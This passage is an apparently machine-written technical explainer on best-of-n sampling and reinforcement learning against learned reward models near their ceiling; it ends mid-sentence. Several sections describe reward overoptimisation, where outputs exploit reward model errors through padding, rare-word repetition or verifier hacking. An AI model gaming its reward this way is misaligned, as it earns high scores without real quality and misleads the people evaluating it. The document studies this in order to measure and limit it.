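# Diminishing returns from search against a learned reward model near its ceiling

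## What searching against a learned reward model involves

A reward model is a neural network that scores the output of another AI system, such as a chatbot's answer or a generated image. Developers build one by collecting judgements of quality from people or other models and fitting the network to predict them. They can then pursue high scores by drawing many outputs and keeping the best-scoring one, or by training the system until its ordinary outputs score well. They can also do both, but it is unclear how much selecting the best output still adds once training has achieved most of the possible gain in score.

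Suppose a developer has trained a chat model against a reward model whose maximum score is 10, and the chat model's answers to a set of test questions average 9.5. The developer is considering generating 16 answers to every question and returning only the one that scores highest. This could raise the average score by at most half a point, and generating the answers would take 16 times as much compute. The developer can't tell from the average alone whether the half-point gain is achievable or whether any user would notice it.

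Researchers call the chat model a policy, meaning a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. The policy is called the base model before training against a reward and the tuned model afterwards. The headroom, here 0.5, is the difference between the highest score the reward model gives and the policy's average score.

### Where the scores come from

Most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. So annotators typically see a prompt with two answers and pick the better, and the reward model has to turn thousands of such picks into a number for each answer. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, then

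$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

When two answers have equal scores, an annotator has a 50% chance of choosing either one. The chance of choosing the higher-scoring answer is about 73% when the scores differ by 1, about 88% when they differ by 2, and about 95% when they differ by 3. If the developer's scale were in these units, an annotator would choose an answer scoring 10 over one scoring 9.5 about 62% of the time, which is a mild preference.

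To train such a model, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that produces a single number from its internal representation of the prompt and answer. They then adjust the weights to make the following loss small, where $r_c$ is the score of the answer the annotator chose and $r_r$ the score of the one the annotator rejected:

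$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.31 when the chosen answer leads by 1, and 0.05 when it leads by 3. It keeps shrinking as the lead grows and never reaches zero, so the formula sets no maximum score.

The scores also have no fixed zero. Adding 100 to every score leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged, which is why Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparison data can identify only differences in reward. Annotators compare answers to the same prompt, so shifting the scores of all answers to one prompt by the same amount would not contradict any comparison. A raw score of 9.5 therefore means very little by itself. To compare several reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) first shifted each model's scores so that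 the untrained policy averaged zero.

Some reward models have a fixed maximum score. Outcome reward models, which are common for mathematics, estimate the probability that a solution is correct, so their scores can't exceed 1. The developer's 10-point scale also has a fixed maximum.

Lambert notes that the answer labeled as chosen in a comparison is often just better than the alternative shown. Both may be wrong, so a high score is closer to a prediction that an answer will win comparisons than to a guarantee that it is good.

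### Selecting outputs and training the policy

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use the scores. The system draws $n$ outputs for a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user receives the one with the highest score. The policy's weights don't change. Lambert says that "Pro" tiers of chat products often use related techniques, which devote extra computation to a query.

Best-of-n can also be applied to the starting noise of an image model. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise fixes the final image, and some starting noises lead to better images than others. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) draw a batch of noises, generate an image from each, and keep the one with the best score. They call this random search and measure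 its compute in passes through the network. One of their image models uses 250 passes per image, so sixteen candidates take 4,000 passes.

Either way, the quantity to follow is the expected score of the winner. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, write it as

$$B_N = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{i \le N} r(x_i, c)\right]$$

where $c$ is a prompt, $x_1, \dots, x_N$ are independent draws for it, and the average also runs over prompts. With $N = 1$ this is just the policy's average score. As $N$ grows, the result depends more and more on the upper tail, the rare, highest-scoring part of what the policy produces. Two policies with the same average can gain very different amounts from search if one of them has a longer tail.

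The second way to use a reward model is reinforcement learning. The policy generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Left alone, this process can carry the policy far from where it began and into outputs that exploit errors in the reward model. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for distance. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, they maximise

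$$\mathbb{E}[r(x, y)] - \tau \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output, $\pi$ is the policy being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen reference, usually the policy from before this stage. $\tau$ sets the weight on distance from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$.

The distance is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution over outputs has moved from another:

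$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, and the reference gives each a 50% chance. If the tuned policy gives the first answer 90%, the divergence is $0.9 \log 1.8 + 0.1 \log 0.2$, or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the divergence isn't strictly a distance, though people in the field call it one. The version in the penalty grows large when the tuned policy favours outputs that the reference would almost never produce.

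Best-of-n also changes the distribution of responses that users receive. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, and *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) uses this bound to equalise the optimisation pressure on different reward models. Training can stand in for best-of-n sampling. *BOND* (2024) trains a policy to match the best-of-n distribution, so that a single sample from it is like the best of n samples from the original policy.

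### What each method costs, and when

Training the policy against the reward model takes a lot of compute once, but doesn't increase the compute needed to generate each output afterward. Best-of-n avoids this training, but uses about $n$ times as much compute for every output.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured generation time for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an openly available image model, and a version of it tuned by reinforcement learning. Either version took 1.75 seconds to produce one image on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Best-of-16 took 28.7 seconds, and nearly all of the extra time went to generation, since scoring added only 0.04 seconds per image. Serving single images from the tuned model instead of best-of-16 from the base model saves enough processor time to offset 1,000 processor-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts. The training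 run reportedly took about 2,000 hours, which raises the break-even point to about 267,000 prompts.

This comparison is useful for someone choosing between the methods, but the developer with the 9.5 average has already done the training. Adding search would take sixteen times the compute for every future answer and raise the score by at most half a point.

Search also adds delay. Selection needs complete candidates, so the system can't start showing an answer while still writing it. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) rejects best-of-n for live voice conversations for this reason, and instead trains the generator on pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring replies.

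### The score and the quality behind it

So far "better" has meant "higher-scoring", but a higher-scoring answer is not always better. The proxy reward is the score that selection or training raises. The true reward is the quality that the score is supposed to measure, such as whether the answer is correct or whether it serves the person asking well. Overoptimisation is raising the proxy reward so far that the true reward stalls or falls.

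Overoptimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimised policy can score well on new prompts too. Lambert's examples include long, confident-sounding answers that score highly without being more helpful, and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise the score. Selecting outputs can produce the same effect without any training. When Ma and colleagues chose images by how strongly a classifier recognised the requested object, the chosen images became less varied as the search grew, which they called verifier hacking.

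Measuring true reward is expensive because it usually means asking people. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. It supplied the comparisons for training smaller proxy reward models, and could then score any number of outputs at little expense. As they optimised against a proxy, the gold score rose and then fell.

A trial with real outputs needs a similar separation between the picker, which selects one of the draws, and the judge, a different model or person that decides whether the selected output is good. If one model does both jobs, its mistakes as picker don't show up in the results. It also helps to know the upper limit for any picker, which is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ draws is correct. A picker with access to the judge's verdicts would reach that limit. In Bhatnagar's tests of the untuned image model, two automatic judges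 determined which images were correct. Sixteen draws included a correct image for 75.6% of prompts, but a practical picker found one for only 58.8%.

### Three different ceilings

People say that a system has "hit the ceiling" of its reward model, and they can mean any of three things.

The score ceiling is the highest score the reward model gives in practice. When a reward checks the spelling of text in an image, no image can score higher once every letter matches the request, however much better it looks. Wang and Ying saw this effect in text rendering, where tuned models started well ahead of the base model, but their lead shrank with more draws as they approached the maximum score and the base model caught up.

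Another limit is the sampling ceiling, the best output a policy produces within a given number of draws. It depends on both the policy and the number of draws, and it can be far below the top of the scale. Bhatnagar found ten prompts for which 1,024 images from the base model yielded no confirmed success. One asked for a green laptop left of a pink pizza. The tuned model produced a correct image for that prompt, but the base model's draws didn't include one, so a better selection method would not have helped. More draws can raise this ceiling. The base model had failed on twenty prompts at 128 draws, and these ten were the ones that remained at 1,024.

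The useful limit is the proxy score beyond which a higher score no longer means a better output. For example, annotators may tend to choose the more thorough of two answers. Longer answers then cover more of what the user needs up to a score of 9, but beyond that they contain padding and the score still rises. This limit comes from errors in the reward model, so drawing more answers doesn't change it.

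The three can come in any order, and the developer's prospects depend on which comes first. If the useful limit is at 9, the tuned model's average is already past it, and best-of-16 would tend to return the most padded answer of each batch. Training might instead have left the model giving nearly the same answer sixteen times, in which case search would use sixteen times as much compute and change almost nothing. Several studies that Bhatnagar cites report that reinforcement learning reduces the variety of a model's outputs.

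The average can also hide differences between prompts. A mean of 9.5 could come from answers that all score about 9.5, or from answers that score the maximum of 10 on nine prompts in ten and 5 on the tenth. In the second case, search can't raise the score on most prompts, because every candidate already scores 10, but it has five points of headroom on the rest. It is therefore better to measure headroom separately for each prompt.

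### "Near the ceiling" as a measurement

The ceiling in the example was easy to see because the scale stops at 10. Many reward models are trained with the Bradley-Terry method, which leaves scores unbounded, so nobody can tell from the scale how far a score is from the top. Gao and colleagues ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, and proxy scores appeared to keep growing, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. A developer looking only at those scores would not have seen a ceiling, even in runs where the gold score had started to fall.

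So a claim that a system is near its ceiling needs evidence that fits the kind of ceiling meant. Finding the score ceiling requires measuring how high scores go across many prompts and many kinds of output. Finding the sampling ceiling requires many samples from the particular policy, and finding the useful limit requires a judge other than the reward model.

The developer's decision about the sixteen answers depends on three questions. Does search on a tuned model stop improving the outputs, or does it keep improving them more slowly? If it stops, is the cause the reward model's scale, the policy's lack of variety, or scores that no longer track quality? Which measurements would distinguish these causes before the developer starts generating sixteen answers to every question?

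## What theory predicts about gains near a ceiling

How much search adds to a tuned model depends on how widely the scores of its outputs vary and how accurate the reward model is. The simplest case is a perfect reward model, whose score is the true reward, so every gain in score is a gain in quality.

### Search with a perfect reward model

If a policy's answers to a prompt have normally distributed scores with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $n$ answers beats the policy's average by about $1.03\sigma$ for $n = 4$, $1.77\sigma$ for $n = 16$ and $2.34\sigma$ for $n = 64$. The gain grows roughly as $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$, though this formula overestimates it at practical sizes, giving $2.88\sigma$ for $n = 64$.

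Normally distributed scores have no maximum, yet the returns from search still diminish. Going from 1 draw to 4 gains $1.03\sigma$, going from 4 to 16 adds $0.74\sigma$, and going from 16 to 64 adds $0.58\sigma$, though each step takes four times as many additional draws as the one before. A flattening curve of score against $n$ is therefore not evidence of a ceiling.

The formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original policy gives 0.64 for 4 draws, 1.84 for 16 and 3.17 for 64. Many papers treat it as exact, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability $1 - 2^{-n}$, so the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$,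 or about 0.69, while the formula keeps growing with $n$.

The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to come up twice. If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2n(n-1)\delta$. Long answers from a varied policy have a tiny $\delta$, but training can make it large. Suppose a tuned model gives its highest-scoring answer 20% of the time. Sixteen draws include that answer 97% of the time, so further draws change almost nothing, and the divergence levels off at $\log 5$, or about 1.61. For such a model, the formula overestimates how much search changes the output distribution.

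### Search on top of training

Let $F(s)$ be the probability that one answer from the base model scores at most $s$. The best of $m$ answers scores at most $s$ only if all $m$ of them do, which has probability $F(s)^m$. Now suppose training has worked so well that a single answer from the tuned model follows exactly this best-of-m distribution. The best of $n$ tuned answers then scores at most $s$ with probability

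$$\left(F(s)^m\right)^n = F(s)^{mn}$$

Best-of-n from the tuned model is therefore the same as best-of-mn from the base model. *BOND* uses this fact to avoid large batches during training. It trains a policy to match the best of a few draws from a recent copy of itself, updates the copy, and repeats. In the ideal case, six rounds of matching best-of-2 amount to best-of-64.

With normal scores and $m = n = 64$, the combination is equivalent to taking the best of 4,096 draws from the base model, which averages about $3.63\sigma$ above the base model's mean. Training supplies $2.34\sigma$ of this, and search adds a substantial $1.3\sigma$ or so. Search would have added more to the base model, because the tuned model's scores vary less. The best of 64 normal draws has a standard deviation of only about $0.45\sigma$.

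When scores have a maximum, search can add less to a tuned model than to its base model. If the base model's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, the best of $n$ averages $n/(n+1)$, so its single answers average 0.50 and its best of 16 averages 0.94. If a tuned model's single answers have the same score distribution as the base model's best of 9, they average 0.90. The tuned model's best of 16 is then equivalent to the base model's best of 144, which averages 0.993. The gain from drawing sixteen answers falls from 0.44 for the base model to 0.09 for the tuned model.

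Yet search closes 88% of the base model's headroom and 93% of the tuned model's. The tuned model gains little because it has little headroom left. On the developer's 10-point scale, if the base model's scores are uniform and the tuned model is equivalent to best-of-19 sampling from it, the tuned model would average 9.5, as in the example. Taking the best of sixteen draws would raise that average to 9.97, closing almost all of the remaining half-point.

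Uniform scores are a favourable case, since answers just below the maximum are as common as any others. If the density of scores instead falls in a straight line to zero at the maximum, the base model averages 0.33, the best-of-9 tuned model averages 0.72, and the best of sixteen draws from the tuned model averages 0.93. Search then closes about three-quarters of the gap between the tuned model's average and the maximum. It takes more draws to get close to the maximum when fewer answers score near it.

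### Win rates have a ceiling of their own

The uniform example also applies to scores that have no maximum if we replace each score with its percentile among the base model's answers to the same prompt. The base model's percentiles are uniform between 0 and 1 however the original scores are distributed, provided ties are rare. A policy's average percentile is also its win rate, which is how often one of its answers outscores a random answer from the base model.

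Best-of-n therefore has a win rate of $n/(n+1)$ against the policy it draws from when scores are continuous, as *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is an upper bound when the number of possible outputs is finite. In the example with 64 draws at each stage, training brings the win rate against the base model to 98.5%. Search can add little to that because a win rate can't exceed 100%, so it raises the win rate only to 99.98%, even though the underlying score rises by another $1.3\sigma$.

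Comparing the selected answer with a single answer from the tuned model causes the opposite problem. With sixteen draws, the selected answer wins 94% of the time however close the scores are, even if they all fall between 9.500 and 9.501. A win rate computed with the same reward model that selects the answer therefore can't show whether search is still worthwhile.

Win rates allow a fair comparison between search and training at the same KL divergence from the base model. Gui and colleagues derived the policy with the highest possible win rate for each KL divergence and compared it with best-of-n. The largest difference in win rate was less than one percentage point, at $n = 2$, and the difference shrinks as $n$ grows. By this measure, even ideal training could barely improve on best-of-n without moving further from the base model.

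### Why the spread of scores matters

Training with a KL penalty aims at a different distribution from best-of-m. If training finds the exact optimum, the probability of each output under the tuned policy is

$$\pi_t(y) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)}}{Z(t)}, \qquad Z(t) = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{t\, r(y)}$$

where $t = 1/\tau$, so a weaker penalty means a larger $t$. This is called exponential tilting. Each extra point of score multiplies an output's probability, relative to the others, by $e^t$.

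The effect of a weaker penalty on the average score follows from differentiating $\log Z(t)$. The derivative of $Z$ brings down one factor of $r(y)$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log Z(t) = \frac{Z'(t)}{Z(t)} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]$$

which is the tuned policy's average score. Differentiating again gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r] = \frac{Z''(t)}{Z(t)} - \left(\frac{Z'(t)}{Z(t)}\right)^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r^2] - \left(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[r]\right)^2 = \mathrm{Var}_{\pi_t}(r)$$

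During training, the average score rises at a rate equal to the current variance of the score. Search also depends on this variance, so training and search both slow down as it shrinks.

When scores are normally distributed, tilting doesn't narrow their spread, because multiplying a normal density by $e^{ts}$ raises its mean by $t\sigma^2$ and leaves its variance at $\sigma^2$. A policy that tilting has raised by $2.34\sigma$ therefore gains another $2.34\sigma$ from the best of 64 samples. A policy that matches the best-of-64 distribution has the same average score but gains only $1.3\sigma$, so the average alone doesn't determine the gain from further search. A tilt that raises the mean of a normal score by $k\sigma$ has a KL divergence of $k^2/2$ from the original policy, so the mean gain grows with the square root of the divergence. Gao and colleagues saw roughly this growth in their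 proxy scores.

*BOND* explains why the two policies differ by showing that best-of-n is itself an exponential tilt, with the logarithm of the answer's percentile as the reward and a penalty weight of $1/(n-1)$. That reward has a maximum of zero, and its variance under best-of-n is $1/n^2$ for continuous scores. Best-of-n therefore behaves like training near a ceiling, even when the original score has no ceiling.

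When scores have a maximum, a high average limits their variance. On a scale from 0 to 10, scores that average 9.5 can have a variance of at most $(10 - 9.5)(9.5 - 0) = 4.75$, reached only if every answer scores either 0 or 10. At an average of 9.9, the limit is 0.99. Tilting the uniform scores from the earlier example with $t = 10$ raises their average from 0.50 to 0.90 and cuts their standard deviation from 0.29 to 0.10. The best of sixteen answers from this tilted distribution averages 0.994, nearly the same as the 0.993 for the best of sixteen from the tuned model equivalent to best-of-9.

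Real training may not reach either ideal, because it runs for a limited time on a limited set of prompts. It can also remove more variation than the penalty alone would require. The calculations show only how much variation could survive, so a developer still has to measure how much remains after training.

### When the base model catches up

Comparing the tuned model with the base model at the same number of draws requires more than their averages. Let $Q(u)$ be the score that a fraction $u$ of a policy's outputs fall at or below, so that $Q(0.5)$ is the median. The quantile lift $\Delta Q(u)$ is the tuned model's $Q(u)$ minus the base model's, averaged over prompts. Wang and Ying prove that the tuned model's advantage in expected score at $n$ draws is

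$$A_n = \int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\; n u^{n-1}\, du$$

The weight $n u^{n-1}$ is the probability density of the winning draw's percentile. With one draw, every part of the distribution counts equally. With 16 draws, the top tenth carries 81% of the weight, and with 128 draws, the top hundredth carries 72%. Training that improves typical outputs but not the rare best ones therefore has a large effect at one draw and very little at 128.

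Three invented lifts show what can happen. Each gives the tuned model an advantage of 0.100 at a single draw.

| Quantile lift from lowest to highest score | 1 draw | 4 draws | 16 draws | 128 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 throughout | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Falls steadily from 0.2 to 0 | 0.100 | 0.040 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Falls steadily from 0.225 to −0.025 | 0.100 | 0.025 | −0.010 | −0.023 |

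If scores are normally distributed, tilting raises every quantile by the same amount, so the lift is constant. If both models have the same maximum score, the lift falls to zero as their best outputs approach it, even when nothing is wrong with the tuned model. A reversal requires the tuned model's best outputs to score worse than the base model's, a pattern Wang and Ying measured on difficult image prompts.

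Ideal training can't cause a reversal, in which the base model overtakes the tuned model. Best-of-m and exponential tilting both belong to a family that Gui and colleagues describe, in which each output's probability is its base probability times a factor that never falls as the score rises. Such reweighting can't lower any quantile of the score. If a reversal occurs, something other than reweighting by this score has happened. Training may have made rare solutions even rarer, or the test may use prompts or a reward that the training did not.

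The same weights also limit how much search can add to any policy, whatever the shape of its scores. For a single prompt, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

$$\text{gain from } n \text{ draws} \;\le\; \sigma\, \frac{n-1}{\sqrt{2n-1}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the policy's scores on that prompt. The limit is $2.69\sigma$ for sixteen draws. If the developer's tuned model gives answers whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.05, best-of-16 can add no more than 0.13 points, even though the headroom is half a point.

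### Search with an inaccurate reward model

With a perfect reward model, extra draws may be wasteful but never make the output worse. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed what happens when the reward model makes mistakes. They measure its error as the average squared difference between the proxy reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$ on the policy's own outputs:

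$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[(\hat r(y) - r^*(y))^2\right]$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the policy that supplies the draws. They compare best-of-n with some better policy $\pi^*$ that the developer would like to match. The shortfall in true reward is called regret. Matching $\pi^*$ is harder when it favours answers that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ rarely gives, and a coverage coefficient captures this:

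$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

A larger $C$ means that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ covers the good answers less well. For true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that once $n$ is large enough compared with $C$,

$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The coverage term $C/n$ falls as $n$ grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain a good answer. The error term $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$ rises because selection increasingly favours rare outputs, on which the reward model can be badly wrong without much effect on its average error. Best-of-n makes any output at most $n$ times as likely as it is in a single draw, so the mean squared error on selected answers can be as high as $n\varepsilon^2$, and its square root gives the error term.

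With $C = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the two terms add up to 0.29 at 16 draws and 0.14 at 64. The sum is lowest at about 86 draws, then rises to 0.18 at 256 and 0.32 at 1,024. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so these numbers show only the shape of the trade-off, and a developer can't use them to choose the number of draws.

A rising upper bound doesn't prove that performance gets worse, so Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which the regret of best-of-n grows as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, up to logarithmic factors. In other cases, its regret is at least roughly $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ for every $n$. The lowest regret that any method can guarantee is proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, which is smaller than $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ when $\varepsilon$ is small. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a modest $C$, the guarantee is roughly 0.01, compared with 0.05 for best-of-n.

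Best-of-n does better when $\pi^*$ makes no answer more than $C_\infty$ times as likely as $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ does. The coverage term then falls as $e^{-n/C_\infty}$, so the developer can stop drawing answers before the error term has grown much. With a well-chosen $n$, the regret is about $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_\infty}$, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound can be large even when $C$ is small, because $C_\infty$ can be exponentially larger than $C$.

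### Tuning uses up some of the safe search

For example, suppose one in every 1,000 of the base model's answers is a dud that the reward model scores above all other answers. Best-of-16 returns a dud for 1.6% of prompts, and best-of-1,000 returns one for 63%. Now suppose training against the same reward model has reproduced best-of-64, so about 6% of the tuned model's single answers are duds. Best-of-16 from the tuned model is then equivalent to best-of-1,024 from the base model, and it returns a dud for 64% of prompts.

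Sixteen draws were nearly harmless for the base model but are disastrous for the tuned one. Training and sampling exploit the same mistakes, so the relevant number of draws is the product $mn$. A developer who tested best-of-16 before training can't assume it is still safe afterwards, and has to measure the error $\varepsilon$ again on the tuned model's outputs, where mistakes that favour bad answers are more common. More preference data can lower the error and so raise the number of draws worth making.

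Huang and colleagues propose an alternative, inference-time pessimism, that separates the number of draws from the strength of selection. It uses one batch of answers to compute a cut-off score, then goes through a fresh batch, rejecting answers below the cut-off and accepting those above it with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. An answer with an extreme score is more likely to be accepted than the others, but it isn't chosen automatically.

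More draws bring the method closer to its intended distribution, so its guarantee doesn't weaken as $n$ grows. Actual performance can still decline if it starts out better than the guarantee. The developer must also choose the selection strength, and the ideal setting depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, which are usually unknown.

### A dispute about whether best-of-n is optimal

Block also co-wrote a reply that defends best-of-n. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, object to measuring a reward model by its squared error. Doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-n selects. They also doubt that expected true reward means much when people only ever supply comparisons. They measure success by win rate instead, and the reward model's error by how often it disagrees with the true reward about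 which of two answers from the policy is better. Writing this pairwise error as $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$, and again leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that

$$\text{win-rate regret} \;\lesssim\; n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_n$$

where $\mathcal{E}_n$ is the part of $\pi^*$ that stays out of reach if no answer may become more than $n$ times as likely. They also prove a matching lower bound for every method that works by drawing and scoring answers. With a well-chosen $n$, best-of-n is therefore optimal for win rate up to a logarithmic factor.

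The two papers are consistent with each other. Earlier lower bounds for expected reward relied on rare answers with a very high true reward, and missing those answers greatly lowers expected reward but hardly affects how often a policy wins. Which analysis to use depends on whether the developer cares how much better an answer is or only how often it is better. If the true reward has a firm maximum and the tuned model is already near it, no answer can be much better than the average, so the choice matters less. It matters more if the proxy score is near its ceiling but the true reward could still rise a lot.

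Huang and colleagues report several cases in which pessimism achieved a higher reward than best-of-n, but Sriraman and Block read the same experiments as mostly favouring best-of-n when $n$ is well chosen. Choosing $n$ well is hard because the point at which more draws begin to hurt can differ from prompt to prompt.

The papers agree that large $n$ is dangerous, because the term $n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ grows with every draw. To avoid this, Sriraman and Block suggest drawing $n$ answers, keeping the highest-scoring fraction $1/M$, and returning one of those at random. With 64 draws and $M = 16$, the user receives one of the top four answers at random. The regret is then at most about $M\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M + 1/n$, so extra draws no longer increase the risk from the reward model's errors, although $M$ still has to be chosen.

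These guarantees help little if the reward model ranks the tuned model's answers badly. With a pairwise error of 30%, the term $n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$ exceeds 1 at four draws. Win rates can't differ by more than 1, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

### Why accuracy is enough for search but not for training

Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If a reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly, best-of-n returns the best answer in the batch, whether it leads by 5 points or by 0.001. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n in this sense, but not always optimal for training.

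Policy gradient methods are a family of reinforcement learning methods that make outputs more likely in proportion to how well they score. If the policy's likely answers all have similar scores, the learning signal almost vanishes. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is provably at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the reward model's scores for the initial policy's answers. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and very small learning steps, which real training only approximates.

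To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using the existing reward model ArmoRM as the gold reward model. They built one proxy by moving the gold scores closer together without changing their order. This proxy was perfectly accurate, but after they put all the reward models on a common scale, its variance was 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for five ordinary proxies. The ordinary proxies correctly ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers.

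The gold score rose much more slowly under the perfectly accurate proxy than under less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on an ordinary proxy even worked better than training on the gold score directly. Across the reward models, the early rise in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Accuracy still mattered over longer runs, because the gold score levelled off sooner under the ordinary proxies and could fall as the policy exploited their errors.

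Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that which of two reward models works better for training can depend on the initial policy. A reward model that improved the base model quickly may therefore give the tuned model's answers nearly identical scores and improve it very little further.

Search may still be useful when training stalls near the score ceiling. Suppose sixteen answers score between 9.50 and 9.51 but differ widely in true quality, because the reward model compresses its highest scores. Policy gradient would learn slowly from such small differences, but best-of-16 would still find the best answer if the scores rank the answers correctly. When the gaps are this narrow, however, small errors in the scores can easily change the ranking. If several answers receive exactly the maximum score, best-of-n can only choose among them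 at random.

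## Experiments with a simulated true reward

Developers can't work out from the theoretical bounds how many draws are too many. They have to measure the true quality of the outputs that search selects, at every strength from one draw to thousands. One experiment from 2026 needed scores for just over a million answers, so the researchers used a gold reward model instead of human raters.

### How the experiments work

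Later work follows the method of Gao and colleagues, in which a gold reward model takes the place of human annotators. The gold model scores two answers to the same prompt, and the researchers label the higher-scoring one as preferred. They train a smaller proxy reward model on many such labels, but not on the scores themselves. Then they optimise against the proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and record the gold score of the outputs at each stage.

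Their gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers held back a tenth of them for testing. In most runs the policy had 1.2 billion parameters and had been trained on human demonstrations, but not with any reward model.

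The researchers need only one large pool of answers per prompt to evaluate best-of-$n$. From a pool of 60,000, they can calculate the average result of best-of-10 over all the ways of choosing ten answers, and likewise for any other $n$ up to the size of the pool. These estimates are far less noisy than those from drawing a new batch for each $n$.

The curves are smooth only when averaged over many prompts, and results for a single prompt are erratic. In one example, a 12-million-parameter proxy ranked answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The top answer out of 10 was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The top answer out of 100 was about a tornado full of debris, with a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about potholes, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

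### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues measure optimisation by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n, they found that the average gold score follows

$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning

$$R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score is zero at the start by convention, and each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. In both formulas, $\alpha$ controls how steeply the gold score rises, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the rise turns into a fall.

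The researchers found these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit the data, not by deriving them from theory. They chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data only up to 1,000 draws (a KL divergence of about 6), then ran the experiment up to 60,000 draws (a divergence of about 10). The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence than a good fit to old data. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite, but alternatives with a finite slope either predicted the later part of the curve worse or needed an extra parameter.

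One simple kind of error explains part of the gap between the proxy and gold scores. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed with mean zero. An output with proxy score $s$ then has an expected gold score of

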